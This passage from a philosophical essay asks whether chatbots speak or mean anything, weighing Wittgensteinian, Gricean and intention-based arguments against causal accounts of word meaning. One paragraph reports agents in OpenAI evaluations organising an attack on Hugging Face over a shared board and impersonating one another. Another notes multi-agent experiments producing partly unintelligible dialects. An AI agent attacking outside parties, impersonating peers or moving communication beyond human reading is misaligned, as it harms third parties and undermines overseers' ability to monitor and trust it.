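A chatbot might well output Cavell's question, and it would probably output an apology if the user took offence. Whether this amounts to standing behind its words depends on what comes next. A chatbot with no earlier conversation to be consistent with, like GPT-4, cannot even go back on an apology. A chatbot with a record of past conversations can, but the record doesn't show that it will treat the apology as binding.

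### Lived experience and shared situations

Taylor, whose letter to The Lamp quotes §241 against Griffiths, takes up Griffiths's comparison of fluent words to water running down a deep, smooth channel. He objects that Griffiths considers only the finished channel and not how it formed. Rivers cut their channels slowly and violently, and Taylor thinks people acquire fluency in a similar way, through experience and "the long work of thought". A language model follows statistical patterns, and Taylor compares it to dice, which "can't tell a story".

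But a model's fluency has a history too, even if it is largely the history of other people's lives. It is also doubtful that whether someone is speaking depends on how they learned. Wittgenstein remarks in §6 that pointing at things is an important part of teaching children words because human beings happen to learn that way, not because no other way is imaginable. Someone who woke up able to talk with Swahili speakers about anything they liked would be speaking Swahili, even though she had not worked for it. Taylor also contrasts machines with the women novelists, whose interior lives were real but unrecognised. This brings back the jewel that Griffiths makes fun of, which Wittgenstein does not support. Taylor's closing claim, that language models "do not share a form of life with us", is about what speakers do with one another now, so it does not depend on the history or the interior life.

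Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University, has studied this question for forty years. *Why Computers Still Can't Chat* (Suchman 2026) goes back to ELIZA, the first chatbot, which Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. She argues that the important differences between people and machines have remained through every change of technique since. People work out together what they mean as they go along, in an open world where anything may turn out to be relevant. Suchman holds that this capacity cannot be reduced to the digital input a computer needs.

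Suchman's argument began with her doctoral research at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, which she looks back on in *Talk with Machines, Redux* (2021). She filmed people trying to use a photocopier with a computerised help system. The users talked each step over, pointed at parts of the machine and puzzled over the instructions. The system could detect only a few of their actions, such as pressing a button or opening a door. If they misunderstood an instruction but happened to press the expected button, the system went on to the next step, and they might not discover their mistake for some time.

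Chatbots take in far more than the photocopier did, often including speech and pictures. Translation into digital form does not in itself seem to be the obstacle, since human eyes and ears also turn light and sound into signals. The photocopier study supports a narrower objection. Two people in a room can notice that they have misunderstood each other from a puzzled look or a hand reaching for the wrong tray. A chatbot can correct a misunderstanding once the user types "no, the other Cambridge", but not one that shows only in what the user does away from the screen. Two people on the telephone have the same limitation, and how much it matters depends on the conversation.

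### Playing the game or being part of it

People now have settled ways of asking chatbots questions, correcting them and relying on their answers. Wittgenstein allows for new practices like these. In §18 he compares language to an old city that keeps acquiring new suburbs, and in §23 he says that new language-games come into existence while others die out. Perhaps consulting a chatbot is a new language-game, and the chatbot speaks because it takes part in it.

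Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, accepts the new language-game but denies that the chatbot plays it, much as a tennis ball is part of a game of tennis but doesn't play it. Fenoglio's account relies on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who describes conversation as a kind of scorekeeping. Someone who asserts something takes on a commitment, and the others in the conversation keep track of who is committed to what and whether they are entitled to it. Fenoglio argues that when a person talks with a language model, the person does all of this. Only the human decides whether an output is correct, only humans answer for what follows if someone acts on it, and an output that nobody takes up does not count as a move in the conversation.

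Fenoglio's argument rests on what Wittgenstein says about following rules. Fenoglio holds that a machine can give the right answer to every sum without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means belonging to a practice in which others can correct you and ask you to justify yourself. No fact about the machine on its own could establish that it belongs. He therefore calls the criterion "not behavioral but positional", and holds that a more capable model would be no closer to meeting it. Some other Wittgensteinians go further. Fenoglio describes Bottazzi and colleagues as arguing that models cannot keep track of what a conversation is about through negations and contradictions, so that communication with models is an illusion. He thinks that communication does take place, with the human keeping track of what the words refer to.

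Research on how people use chatbots gives him some support. *Nonhuman situational enmeshments* (2026) analyses video of people using ChatGPT together. They sometimes treat it as a human-like participant, but its role depends on how they fit it into the timing of the conversation. *Interactional foundations for critical AI literacies* places chatbots in a long history of practices, including divination and horoscopes, in which people themselves make sense of what they receive.

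But Fenoglio's first condition looks false as a description of what happens. A chatbot that marks a pupil's French homework applies standards of correctness to the pupil, who usually accepts its corrections. Fenoglio would reply that the output has authority only because people grant it. That is true, but a teacher's authority comes from other people too. If people confer standing on one another, they could in principle confer it on a machine, and Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions might. But he denies that a machine could earn it by becoming more capable. Children seem to earn it this way. Adults start to hold children to their word at about the age when children become able to keep it, and it would be strange if the ability had nothing to do with the change.

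Wittgenstein's idea of *family resemblance* suggests a less absolute view. In §§66–67 he says that board games, card games and ball games share no single feature, only overlapping similarities like those between members of a family. If speaking is like this, critics cannot exclude chatbots just by finding one feature that chatbots lack, and chatbots could take part in some kinds of talk but not others. In a passage that Hacker discusses, Wittgenstein says that a dog can believe its master is at the door, but asks whether it can also believe he will come the day after tomorrow. Nothing in the dog's life would show that it did. Similarly, one might say that a chatbot answers questions and translates but does not promise or console. This view is attractive, but it works only if the similarities matter to the practice of speaking, since even a parrot resembles a speaker in several ways.

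### Agents that act on words

AI agents weaken the claim that machines have only words. In the AI Village, which Kozobarich describes in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, agents have their own computers, memory files, email and a group chat, and are given goals such as opening merchandise stores. An agent that discusses a price with the others and then changes it in the store does something like what Wittgenstein's shopkeeper does with "five".

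Groups of agents also develop their own ways of talking. Emergence AI, a New York company, observes agents in simulated worlds because tests lasting minutes or hours miss how they behave over weeks, as Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergence World*. In its second experiment, which it reported in September 2026, the company started eight worlds with ten agents each. According to iProfesional's *Agentes de IA inventan su propio idioma*, seven worlds each ran on a single model, such as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and one mixed several. The agents had more than 120 tools, and they managed resources, built tools and voted. They lived in their worlds for 16 days, except in the Grok world, where they died out on the fourth day.

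Baronchelli (2026) notes in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* that nobody told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. Expressions appeared and spread anyway. Agents in one world called independent reviewers "cold hands". iProfesional gives counts for some of the other expressions. In the Claude world, agents used "name-first" 1,065 times, and it came to mean taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's name to it. In the mixed world, "cold read" meant an independent check to settle a dispute (1,472 uses). "Ledger remembers who", a warning that everything anyone did would be recorded, appeared nearly 5,000 times.

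Some headlines announced a secret language. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты»*, based on the full report, puts the share of unintelligible messages at 40% for Gemini, 35% for OpenAI's model and 30% for Claude, while iProfesional reports that these shares rose to around 55%, 50% and over 40%. Other language models rated the messages by judging whether a technically trained observer could recover the general sense. Baronchelli adds that Emergence ran each world only once, and that no one has shown that the agents invented a wholly new language or hid anything on purpose.

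What the expressions were used for matters more to the dispute about speaking. "Name-first" is a term for answering for a claim and "cold read" is a term for checking one, both of which Cavell and Fenoglio say a speaker must do. But the models learned from human writing, which is full of ledgers and signatures, and counting uses doesn't show what the agents used the words to do. It would be stronger evidence if agents withdrew claims that failed a cold read, and if other agents then trusted those agents less.

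The *GlossoGen* project ties the words more closely to a task. Elias Stengel-Eskin and Simon Kirby lead it, according to Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026). In *GlossoGen* (2026), teams of agents had to act correctly together over a series of rounds. New codes developed when messages were limited and the agents could discuss each round afterwards. Two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, developed little new language. Even with the loosest message limit, they chose the right actions in only 30.8% of cases, against 92.1% for the proprietary models. The successful teams had a job to do, a reason to be brief and a chance to correct one another, which is close to how Wittgenstein describes a working language-game. Rhees might still say that a code for one job is a set of signals, like the builders' calls, but these agents can also discuss the job.

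A study by Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues, described in *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help* from City St George's, found that groups of 24 to 200 agents settled on shared names by interacting in pairs. Fenoglio calls such conventions stable patterns and says they count as norms only if humans take them up at some stage. He says an exchange between machines that no human ever reads may have effects but has no standing as communication.

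This is hard to reconcile with what happened during some of OpenAI's evaluations in 2026. Agents found a shared message board and used it to organise projects, including an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Baronchelli, drawing on an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood, reports that words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP" acquired practical force among the agents. Some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically after others impersonated them. Fenoglio argues that humans remain accountable for the attack because the agents were pursuing an objective that humans had set. Even if he is right, accountability is a separate matter from whether "STOP" had a use on the board. It seems to have had one before any investigator read it, just as "Slab!" has a use between the builder and his assistant when nobody else is on the site.

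### How much would be enough

Together, these texts suggest what a machine would need in order to share enough of a form of life to count as speaking. Both its own words and those of others would have to make a regular difference to what it did. It would correct others and accept correction, and give up a claim because someone had shown it to be wrong, not merely because someone had objected. It would remain committed to what it had said earlier. It would sometimes have a reason to tell a particular person something, and sometimes a reason to keep quiet. A chatbot that answers isolated questions meets few of these conditions. Agents that work together for weeks meet more of them, though mostly with one another and on tasks that people gave them.

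Some critics say that no machine could ever meet such conditions. An article in Communications of the ACM holds that speakers show that they care about things by taking stands and keeping to them over time, and that machines "do not and cannot care". Evidence about how machines behave could support "do not", but "cannot" needs a further argument, which will be hard to find in Wittgenstein because he makes resemblance to human beings a matter of behaviour. Suchman is nearly as firm, since she expects the difference to outlast each new technique. Birhane and McGann argue more specifically that speakers have bodies, take part in shared activity and run the risk that things will go badly for them, and that the present design of language models probably rules out all three. Their argument would not cover a machine of another design that had something of its own to lose.

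## The argument that words mean nothing without an intention

Defenders of the intention view think that what chatbots lack lies in whatever produces their words, however smoothly those words fit into readers' lives. They differ in this from the followers of Wittgenstein, who focus on the life that people lead with words. Most defenders of the intention view start from Grice's 1957 paper "Meaning". Grice was not writing about machines, though, and his account doesn't by itself imply that a chatbot's words mean nothing.

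### Grice's analysis

Grice begins by distinguishing two uses of the verb "mean". If a patient's spots mean measles, then he has measles. But three rings on a bus bell can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is mistaken. Grice calls the meaning of the spots *natural* and the meaning of the rings *nonnatural*. Words have nonnatural meaning too, so he asks what has to be true of the conductor for the rings to have this kind of meaning.

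On his analysis, the conductor means that the bus is full if he rings the bell with three intentions:

1. He intends the driver to believe that the bus is full.
2. He intends the driver to recognise that he intends this.
3. He intends the driver to believe it at least partly because of that recognition.

The third intention makes sense because the rings alone are poor evidence. If a child has been playing with the bell, the driver can't learn anything about the seats from three rings.

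Grice uses other cases to show why the first intention is not enough. A man who leaves someone else's handkerchief at the scene of a murder wants the detective to suspect its owner. He doesn't mean anything by the handkerchief, and his plan will fail if the detective realises what he intends. The first two intentions together are not enough either. Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, intending her to believe that John is dead and to see that he intends it. Grice thinks Herod has openly let her know that John is dead but hasn't told her so, since the head would have convinced her whatever he intended. A photograph of Mr X's wife with another man would make Mr X suspicious even if he came across it by accident. A drawing of the same scene will do so only if he thinks the person who drew it was trying to inform him, and not just doodling. So a person can mean something by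 showing Mr X the drawing, but not by showing him the photograph.

The analysis also covers effects other than belief. A policeman means something when he waves at a car to stop it, but not when he stops it by standing in the road. Grice adds that recognising the intention must give the hearer a reason to respond, and not merely cause the response. If someone blushed whenever he recognised that a certain grunt was meant to make him blush, the grunt would still mean nothing, because blushing is not under his control.

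By this standard, a chatbot means that Madrid is the capital of Spain only if it intends the user to believe this, partly because the user recognises that intention. Philosophers disagree about whether any chatbot has such intentions. If none does, chatbots mean nothing *by* their outputs, but the outputs themselves could still have meaning.

### From speakers to sentences

Grice also wanted to explain sentence meaning in terms of speaker meaning. He was arguing against a causal theory he took from the philosopher C. L. Stevenson. On this theory, a sign has meaning because it tends to produce a certain attitude in hearers, and because that attitude tends to make speakers produce the sign. Grice objects that men tend to put on tail coats when they are going to a dance, and people who see them tend to conclude that they are, yet putting on a tail coat doesn't *mean* that one is going to a dance.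 The theory also deals only with what a sign means in general, so it can't account for a speaker who means something different by it on a particular occasion. Grice was inclined to think that it gets the order of explanation wrong, and that the general meaning of a sign depends on what people mean by it on particular occasions.

In his first, brief attempt at such an explanation, Grice says that a sentence means that something is so if, roughly, people use it intending to get others to believe it, in the way the analysis describes. Three rings mean that the bus is full because conductors ring three times to tell drivers that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* treats the 1957 paper as the beginning of a theory he developed in later work.

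This explanation mentions what "people" intend, not what the producer of a particular string intends. Suppose a faulty wire makes the bell ring three times. Nobody has meant anything by it, but the driver has heard the signal for a full bus and will reasonably drive past the next stop. A follower of Grice could likewise say that the chatbot's sentence about Madrid has its ordinary meaning because of what English speakers do with those words, although nobody meant anything by this instance of it. Grice comes close to this position when he discusses traffic lights. He is inclined to say that a change to red meant that the traffic was to stop, but finds it very unnatural to say that somebody, such as the local authority, meant this by it. He still thinks that the meaning involves "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions". Anyone who concludes that chatbot outputs are meaningless therefore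 has to argue that words have meaning only if someone means something by them each time they are produced.

### The poem on the beach

In their 1982 essay "Against Theory", the American literary theorists Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels argued that words mean nothing without an intention. They ask the reader to imagine walking along a beach and finding a stanza of a Wordsworth poem in the sand. A wave washes over the beach and, as it retreats, leaves the next stanza below. According to Bewes in *What if?*, they think the walker must either attribute the marks to some agent capable of intentions, such as the sea or Wordsworth's ghost, or conclude that they are random and merely resemble words. Then a submarine surfaces and scientists in lab coats climb out, cheering the success of their experiment. The marks are words after all, because the walker again has an author for them. Knapp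 and Michaels conclude that what a text means and what its author intended are the same thing.

Knapp and Michaels say the only real issue about whether computers can speak is whether they can have intentions, and that the wave poem does not help to decide this. If language models have no intentions, on this view ChatGPT's outputs are not really texts, and anyone who finds meaning in them is under an illusion, though perhaps a harmless one.

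The wave is a poor test of the claim because it lacks much more than an intention. The way words fit together had no influence on how the water moved the sand. Someone who agrees that the marks are not words could be responding to this rather than to the missing intention. Defenders of the arrangement view can therefore accept what Knapp and Michaels say about the beach. They need only add that a language model, unlike a wave, arguably performs an act of putting words in order. Isolating the role of intention would require something that is sensitive to words but intends nothing, and the two sides disagree about whether the products of such a thing have meaning. The submarine doesn't help much either, because the scientists meant to put that poem on that beach, while nobody at Anthropic meant to produce the sentence about Madrid.

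Michaels (2025) explains the example differently in a later essay, *Action/intention/interpretation/ambition*. He says that seeing the marks as a poem already meant seeing them as written by someone who knew English, knew how to write and had the concept of a line of poetry. He doesn't discuss language models, but a defender of the arrangement view could say that a model has something like all three abilities. Michaels would probably answer that readers also see the words as "made to do something". Like Anscombe, he treats an intention as part of what someone does, not as a separate event in the head, so Griffiths's examples of fluent speech don't count against his view.

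Michaels also requires less than Grice. Wittgenstein asked whether he could say "bububu" and mean "If it doesn't rain I shall go for a walk". Michaels thinks that someone in a Wittgenstein reading group could, as a joke that the others would follow. She could even say it to herself while looking at the clouds, with no hearer in mind. On his view, it is enough that what she is doing makes sense to her and that she sees the relevance of being asked what she means. A chatbot would therefore not need the elaborate intentions about hearers that Grice's analysis requires, but its words would still have to be able to make sense to it.

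Bewes, a literary critic, accepts that authors' intentions contribute to what their works mean, but denies that they determine it. He cites *Playing in the Dark*, in which Toni Morrison finds the history of African Americans in works by Poe, Cather and Hemingway, whatever those authors intended. This is a good reason to doubt that meaning and intention are identical, but weaker evidence that meaning can exist without any intention, since all of these works had authors who meant a great deal by them. Ryan Heuser, quoted in *Do LLMs normalise or idealise*, considers authorial intention "abandoned grounds" and would rather explain absurdities in generated texts by their social and historical setting.

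The dispute may now have practical consequences, although Knapp and Michaels wrote in 1982 that it had none. *Against Theory, now with bots!* uses their argument against legal scholars who want free-speech protection to cover the output of algorithms. According to the essay, such programs may be useful, as other commodities are, but that doesn't make their output language.

### The octopus and the parrot

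In AI research, the best-known version of the claim comes from the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in "Climbing towards NLU" (2020). They imagine two English speakers on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and sends the replies itself. Its replies are convincing in small talk, but when a bear attacks the other islander and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it does not know what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they define as a relation between expressions and the communicative intentions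 people use them to convey. In 2021, Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots" because the models string together pieces of language according to how probably they combine, without reference to meaning. They also denied that any communicative intent lies behind the resulting text.

The octopus example's prediction about what such systems could do now looks wrong, since any current chatbot would have plenty to suggest about the bear. The claim about meaning does not depend on that prediction, but it is less appealing without it, because the octopus's failure made its lack of understanding vivid. *Text generated by an LM is not grounded in communicative intent* says its author has long accepted the claim in its title while denying that the models are stochastic parrots.

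People often reply that human beings may be stochastic parrots too. Griffiths's argument from fluency is similar but more careful. Bender (2024) calls the parrot reply dehumanizing. She says that people who make it are aware of their own agency when they speak, but cast doubt on whether the person they are talking to has any. That is a fair complaint against people who exempt themselves, but Griffiths doesn't, since he counts his own talk as fluent. Even if the reply is insulting, it could still be true.

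*The Empirical Triumph of Theory* points out that Bender and her co-authors think words have to be grounded in intent because they regard meaning and intent as separate, whereas the literary theorists Knapp and Michaels deny that anyone can separate them. The researchers' view therefore leaves more room for compromise, since if meaning and intent are separate, something other than an intention might ground the words.

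### From "bat" to every word

The most detailed recent case comes from two philosophers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

1. An output has literal meaning only if its producer has certain intentions and related attitudes, such as beliefs about what the words mean.
2. Language models do not have these attitudes.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

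"Literal meaning" here is sentence meaning, so the conclusion is much stronger than the claim that chatbots mean nothing by what they output. If the conclusion is right, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is not even true when a chatbot produces it. The second premise is based on how models encode and process text, and many philosophers reject it. The first premise applies to people as much as machines, and most of the examples for it are about a speaker called Sita.

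Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and they naturally take her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge what she said to be false. If so, "bat" as she used it meant the animal, although everything her listeners could observe favoured the other reading. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that if Sita could not tell which of the two it was, it would be very strange for her to say the sentence.

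This is their best example, because it is hard to see what else could make her statement false. It also allows for an exception. If Sita overhears the sentence without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, she can still report that someone said a bat was stuck in the window. What "bat" means in her report depends on the earlier speaker's intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider such cases rare among people. Their opponents think that nearly all of a language model's words get their meanings from earlier speakers in a similar way.

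Pronouns are a harder case than "bat". The natural reading of "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses" is that Maya was wearing her own glasses. But if Sita is short-sighted and can see that far only with her red glasses on, the second sentence could easily mean that Sita was wearing her own. With the right background, it could also mean that Maya was wearing Sita's glasses, or Sita Maya's. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that only the speaker's intention can determine which of these four readings is correct. They conclude that if a language model without intentions produces these sentences, nothing determines the reading and the output is, strictly speaking, meaningless.

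The last step is not justified. Even if nothing settles which woman was wearing whose glasses, on all four readings one of the two women was wearing red glasses that belonged to one of them. If neither of them owned any red glasses, the sentence would be false on every reading. The sentence therefore rules something out, which a string of nonsense syllables does not. It is more accurate to say that the output has an indeterminate meaning than that it has none. Intentions may not even determine what a pronoun refers to. In Stone and Stojnić's example, a doctor says something about the wrong patient because he points at her room.

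Context-sensitive words such as "tall" raise a similar question. Sita babysits Malik, a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall, and says that he is quite tall. The average for boys his age is 102–109 cm, so she is right if she is comparing him with other five-year-olds but wrong if she is comparing him with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that her intention generally settles which comparison counts. So when a language model outputs such a sentence, what the sentence says is indeterminate unless the model is "piggy-backing" on what the user wrote.

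The exception is important because chatbots constantly use words whose meaning the user has settled. If a parent asks whether Malik is tall for a five-year-old and the chatbot answers that he is quite tall, the parent has already supplied the comparison. The exception covers fewer cases in which a word is ambiguous, since an answer often contains words that the question did not. Still, it suggests that one person's intention can fix the meaning of a word that someone or something else produces.

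The examples so far concern words that could mean several things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument to every word. They argue that an expression is in itself only a sound or a mark, which people could interpret in infinitely many ways. Its meaning in English depends on conventions, which are arbitrary and vary between places and times. Something therefore has to determine which conventions apply on a given occasion, and they say this is the speaker's intention. "There is something in the boot" can be about the luggage space of a car in British English, but in Canada a boot is something to wear. Sita's intention determines which variety of English she is speaking.

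They think that meaning depends on conventions as well as intentions, so she can't mean whatever she likes. In Toronto, among Canadians, she cannot use the sentence to talk about the back of a car, because she has no reason to expect them to understand it that way.

The "boot" example shows only that an intention may be necessary to choose between two varieties of English that people really speak. It doesn't follow that an intention is necessary when there are no such varieties to choose between. When someone asks a question in English and receives the answer "Madrid is the capital of Spain", there is no rival community that uses those words to say something else. There are possible languages in which the words mean that snow is green, but few speakers have ever formed an intention that excludes those languages.

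Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reply that speakers exclude them without thinking about it. They distinguish explicit attitudes, which people can put into words, from implicit attitudes, which show only in what people do. Speakers don't need to consciously adopt English. Sita understands both senses of "bat", so she has one concept of the animal and another of the equipment. If a belief containing her concept of the animal leads her to say the sentence about the window, she intends to convey that belief. This makes the view plausible even for small children.

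But this account raises a problem about concepts. It treats them as representations inside Sita, and these are physical things just as words are. If words mean nothing in themselves because infinitely many interpretations would fit them, the same seems true of states of Sita's brain. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves say that anyone could interpret the numbers inside a language model in many ways. So something else must make one of Sita's concepts a concept of flying mammals, perhaps its history of contact with them or its role in her life. An opponent can then ask why a word's history among English speakers could not give the word its meaning, whoever or whatever produces it. Wittgenstein describes the general difficulty in §198 of the *Investigations*, where he says that an interpretation hangs in the air together with what it interprets, and cannot support it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye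 could answer that the link between "bat" and bats is a convention, which people might have made differently, while the link between a concept and bats is not. That difference is real, but it shows only that words depend on people, not that each use of a word depends on its producer's intentions.

If the general step fails, Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples would still affect a large share of what chatbots output, because so many sentences contain pronouns or words like "tall". They also mention quantifiers, words for taste, conditionals and verbs such as "believe". But the examples would then show only that many outputs are less definite than they look when the surrounding text doesn't settle what they mean, which is a much weaker claim than that all outputs are meaningless.

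### Why the outputs seem to have meaning

Any theory on which chatbot outputs are meaningless has to explain why millions of people read them and learn things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In their version, an ant crawling over sand happens to leave a trail that looks like the sentence about the bat. Sita would read it easily, and would take it to be about an animal or a piece of equipment, depending on which concept came to mind. They say she would effectively be pretending that a competent speaker of English wrote it, and if pressed, she would agree that the trail itself has no meaning. They call the meaning that readers supply by pretending in this way *ersatz* meaning, and think that chatbot outputs have only this.

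The pretence can be useful. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot outputs that a bat is a mammal and can fly. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, there is no fact about what "bat" means here. But the user does better to take it to mean the animal, because only then is the output relevant to the question, and the user is more likely to learn something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye rely on this practice themselves, since their figures for the height of five-year-old boys come from ChatGPT. This is consistent with their account, on which a meaningless string can still lead a reader to a true belief.

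Two consequences of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view are hard to accept. First, as they openly say, a user who took the answer about mammals to be about cricket bats would not, strictly speaking, have misunderstood it, because there would be nothing to misunderstand. Second, they leave open how the user gains knowledge. People ordinarily learn from others by accepting what they assert, but a meaningless string contains no assertion to accept. If users wrongly believe that the chatbot is asserting something, that might undermine their justification for relying on it. A user who avoids this mistake could perhaps rely on the chatbot as people rely on a thermometer, without supposing that it tells them anything.

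The comparison with the ant also leaves out how often the pretence succeeds. Anyone who read trails in the sand as English would come to believe something true only by luck, but people who read chatbot outputs as English get a lot of correct information. If they read them in some other possible language, they would get mostly rubbish. The obvious explanation is that the model learned from what English speakers wrote, and its developers trained it further to give answers that are correct when read as English. An opponent can say that this history makes the English reading the right one, and not just the most useful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that a reliable connection with the facts is not enough for the relevant kind of meaning, since spots are reliably connected with measles. But spots mean measles only if the patient has measles, whereas a chatbot can output that Sydney is the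 capital of Australia. Most people would call that sentence false, as they would call the conductor's three rings a mistake if there were seats left. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say only that it is false on its most natural interpretation.

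## How words could have meaning without a speaker's intention

Anyone who wants to say outright that a chatbot's sentence about Sydney is false has to explain where its meaning comes from. Stone and Stojnić bring out the difficulty with three claims. Each has good arguments behind it, but they cannot all be true:

1. What chatbots output is meaningful.
2. It is meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
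3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that chatbots' output is not meaningful, and Bender and her colleagues seem to agree. Cappelen and Dever hold that chatbots do have communicative intentions. Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning requires such intentions, even for people, so they see no need for a special theory of meaning for machines.

Stone and Stojnić insist that chatbot output is meaningful partly because critics of chatbots need it to be. Someone who complains that a chatbot has invented a quotation assumes that its words describe a text incorrectly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could rephrase the complaint to say that the chatbot produces strings that readers are likely to take for a false description. Stone and Stojnić find such paraphrases cumbersome. They also worry that the same treatment would make the meaning of human speech an illusion,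 though the strength of this objection depends on their account of human speech.

### Which word did the speaker use?

The sentence "He noticed a weird racket in the closet" could be about sports equipment or a noise. Linguists count these as two words with the same spelling. One goes back through French and Latin names of games to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, and the other began in Middle English as an imitation of a sound. According to the philosopher David Kaplan, the speaker's intention determines which word the speaker has used. Stone and Stojnić think slips of the tongue show that it doesn't.

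Their argument draws on psychologists' models of how people produce speech. The speaker starts with a concept to express, which activates an entry in the *mental lexicon*, a store that links each word to its meaning, grammar and sound. Activation also spreads to related entries, so the concept of a dog activates "dog" but also "cat", "bark" and "bone". The most active entry is selected, and it alone guides the later stages, which supply word order, endings and sounds. This process is automatic and can go wrong at different stages. A speaker who says "fig beet" for "big feet" has selected the right words but misplaced the sounds, while one who says "tennis bat" for "tennis racket" has selected the wrong word.

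This last speaker intended to say "racket" but accidentally said "bat". So intending to produce a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for producing it. Stone and Stojnić argue that the same is true of meaning. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." The contestant loses the point, even if everyone can tell it was a slip. The answer could not be false if "rats" meant nothing here, or if it meant cats.

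On their account, the word someone produces is the one the production process selected. Two speakers use the same word if their entries for it go back, through people who picked it up from one another, to the same coining. Their own explanation of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case of the bat in the window is that Sita's word means the animal because she selected the entry for the animal, and that her intention matters only because it usually leads to the right selection.

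A defender of the intention view can reply that people who make slips are still trying to tell someone something in English, and perhaps this general intention gives the unintended "rats" its ordinary meaning. Slips of the tongue refute the idea that each word needs its own intention, but they don't show that words could have meaning if the speaker intended nothing at all. The woman who mumbles about Madrid in her sleep is a better example of that, because she isn't trying to do anything, yet her sentence seems to be true.

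### Whether a language model selects words

A gust of wind can make a sound like "Spain", but it doesn't select the word from a lexicon. Stone and Stojnić argue that language models do something close enough to selecting words, and that they get their words from texts where those words already have a history.

A model represents each token by an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that training adjusts so that tokens found in similar surroundings have similar numbers. At the first step the two words "racket" share an embedding, because they share a spelling. The model then revises it by a procedure called *attention*. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains how this works. From the embedding of the token under revision, the model computes a list of numbers q, and from that of each token i in the context it computes two more lists, kᵢ and vᵢ. Multiplying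 q and kᵢ entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score for how much token i matters here. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the model turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ)

The revised embedding comes from the weighted sum Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ. The embedding of "racket" moves in different directions depending on whether "tennis" or "din" is nearby and receives a large weight. The model repeats this through many layers. Training rewards separating the two meanings of "racket" because doing so helps the model predict "serve" after one and "banging" after the other.

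Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model encodes "bat" the same way whether the text is about animals or cricket, so nothing inside it could determine which meaning applies. This is true only of the first step of processing. They also object that tokens are often fragments of words, which engineers choose for efficiency rather than meaning. Stone and Stojnić point out that human listeners must also find words in an unbroken stream of sound, where "I want a racket" and "I want to rack it" can sound the same. For them, the relevant question is whether the processing sorts its input into words.

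There is good evidence that language models distinguish between senses of a word, but the account also requires that one sense be selected and cause what comes next, as one entry does in the psychologists' models. A language model could represent both senses of "racket" without there being a clear fact about which it had selected, and Stone and Stojnić admit that identifying the selected item is not straightforward. The word-sense studies they cite are also mostly about BERT, an older model that fills gaps in existing text and was not designed to write replies.

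### From words to sentences

Stone and Stojnić hold that an output is meaningful if it consists of conventional forms with the right causal histories and is supported by "meaningful discourse dynamics". They use this phrase for the rules that connect the sentences of a conversation and determine what words such as "she" and "that" refer to.

They use these rules to explain the doctor who points at Room 9 after his patient has moved out of it. Pointing makes whoever is in the room the most prominent candidate for "she", regardless of whom the doctor has in mind. In another version, he sends the nurse a text meant for his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm", and the nurse carries out a test on a patient. The nurse reads the words correctly, even though the doctor meant something else. If the words needed a matching intention to have any meaning, the nurse would have had no instruction to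 follow.

Writers can't point, so what a pronoun refers to in written text depends more on other rules. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" is Phil if Liz was reacting to what Phil did, and Stanley if the sentence is comparing what happened to Stanley on two occasions. Stone and Stojnić conclude that in a comparison like this, a rule of English ties an unstressed pronoun to the name in the matching position, whatever the speaker intends. They cite an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler, "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers find it odd and take "her" to be a mistaken reference to Reagan, although Thatcher is the only woman mentioned and would make sense. The sentence still seems odd even if the speaker explains that she meant Thatcher.

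If they are right, the sentence about Sita, Maya and the red glasses has several structures, each of which determines who was wearing what. But something has to determine which structure a particular output has. The obvious candidate, as with words, is the process that produced the output. One would then have to find a difference inside the model between the reading on which Liz poked Phil in return and the reading on which she poked Stanley as well. Where there is no such difference, the output is ambiguous.

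Stone and Stojnić think that for a chatbot's text to have meaning, it is enough that engineers have built the chatbot to act in accordance with the conventions of English. They do not claim that it takes part in those conventions, since on the standard account that would require intentions. Similarly, a chess program's output counts as moves in chess even though the program isn't intentionally following the rules. They call meaning "a low bar", and accept that by this standard a simple program that looked up relevant passages and stitched them together with rules for paraphrasing would also produce meaningful text.

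### Borrowed reference

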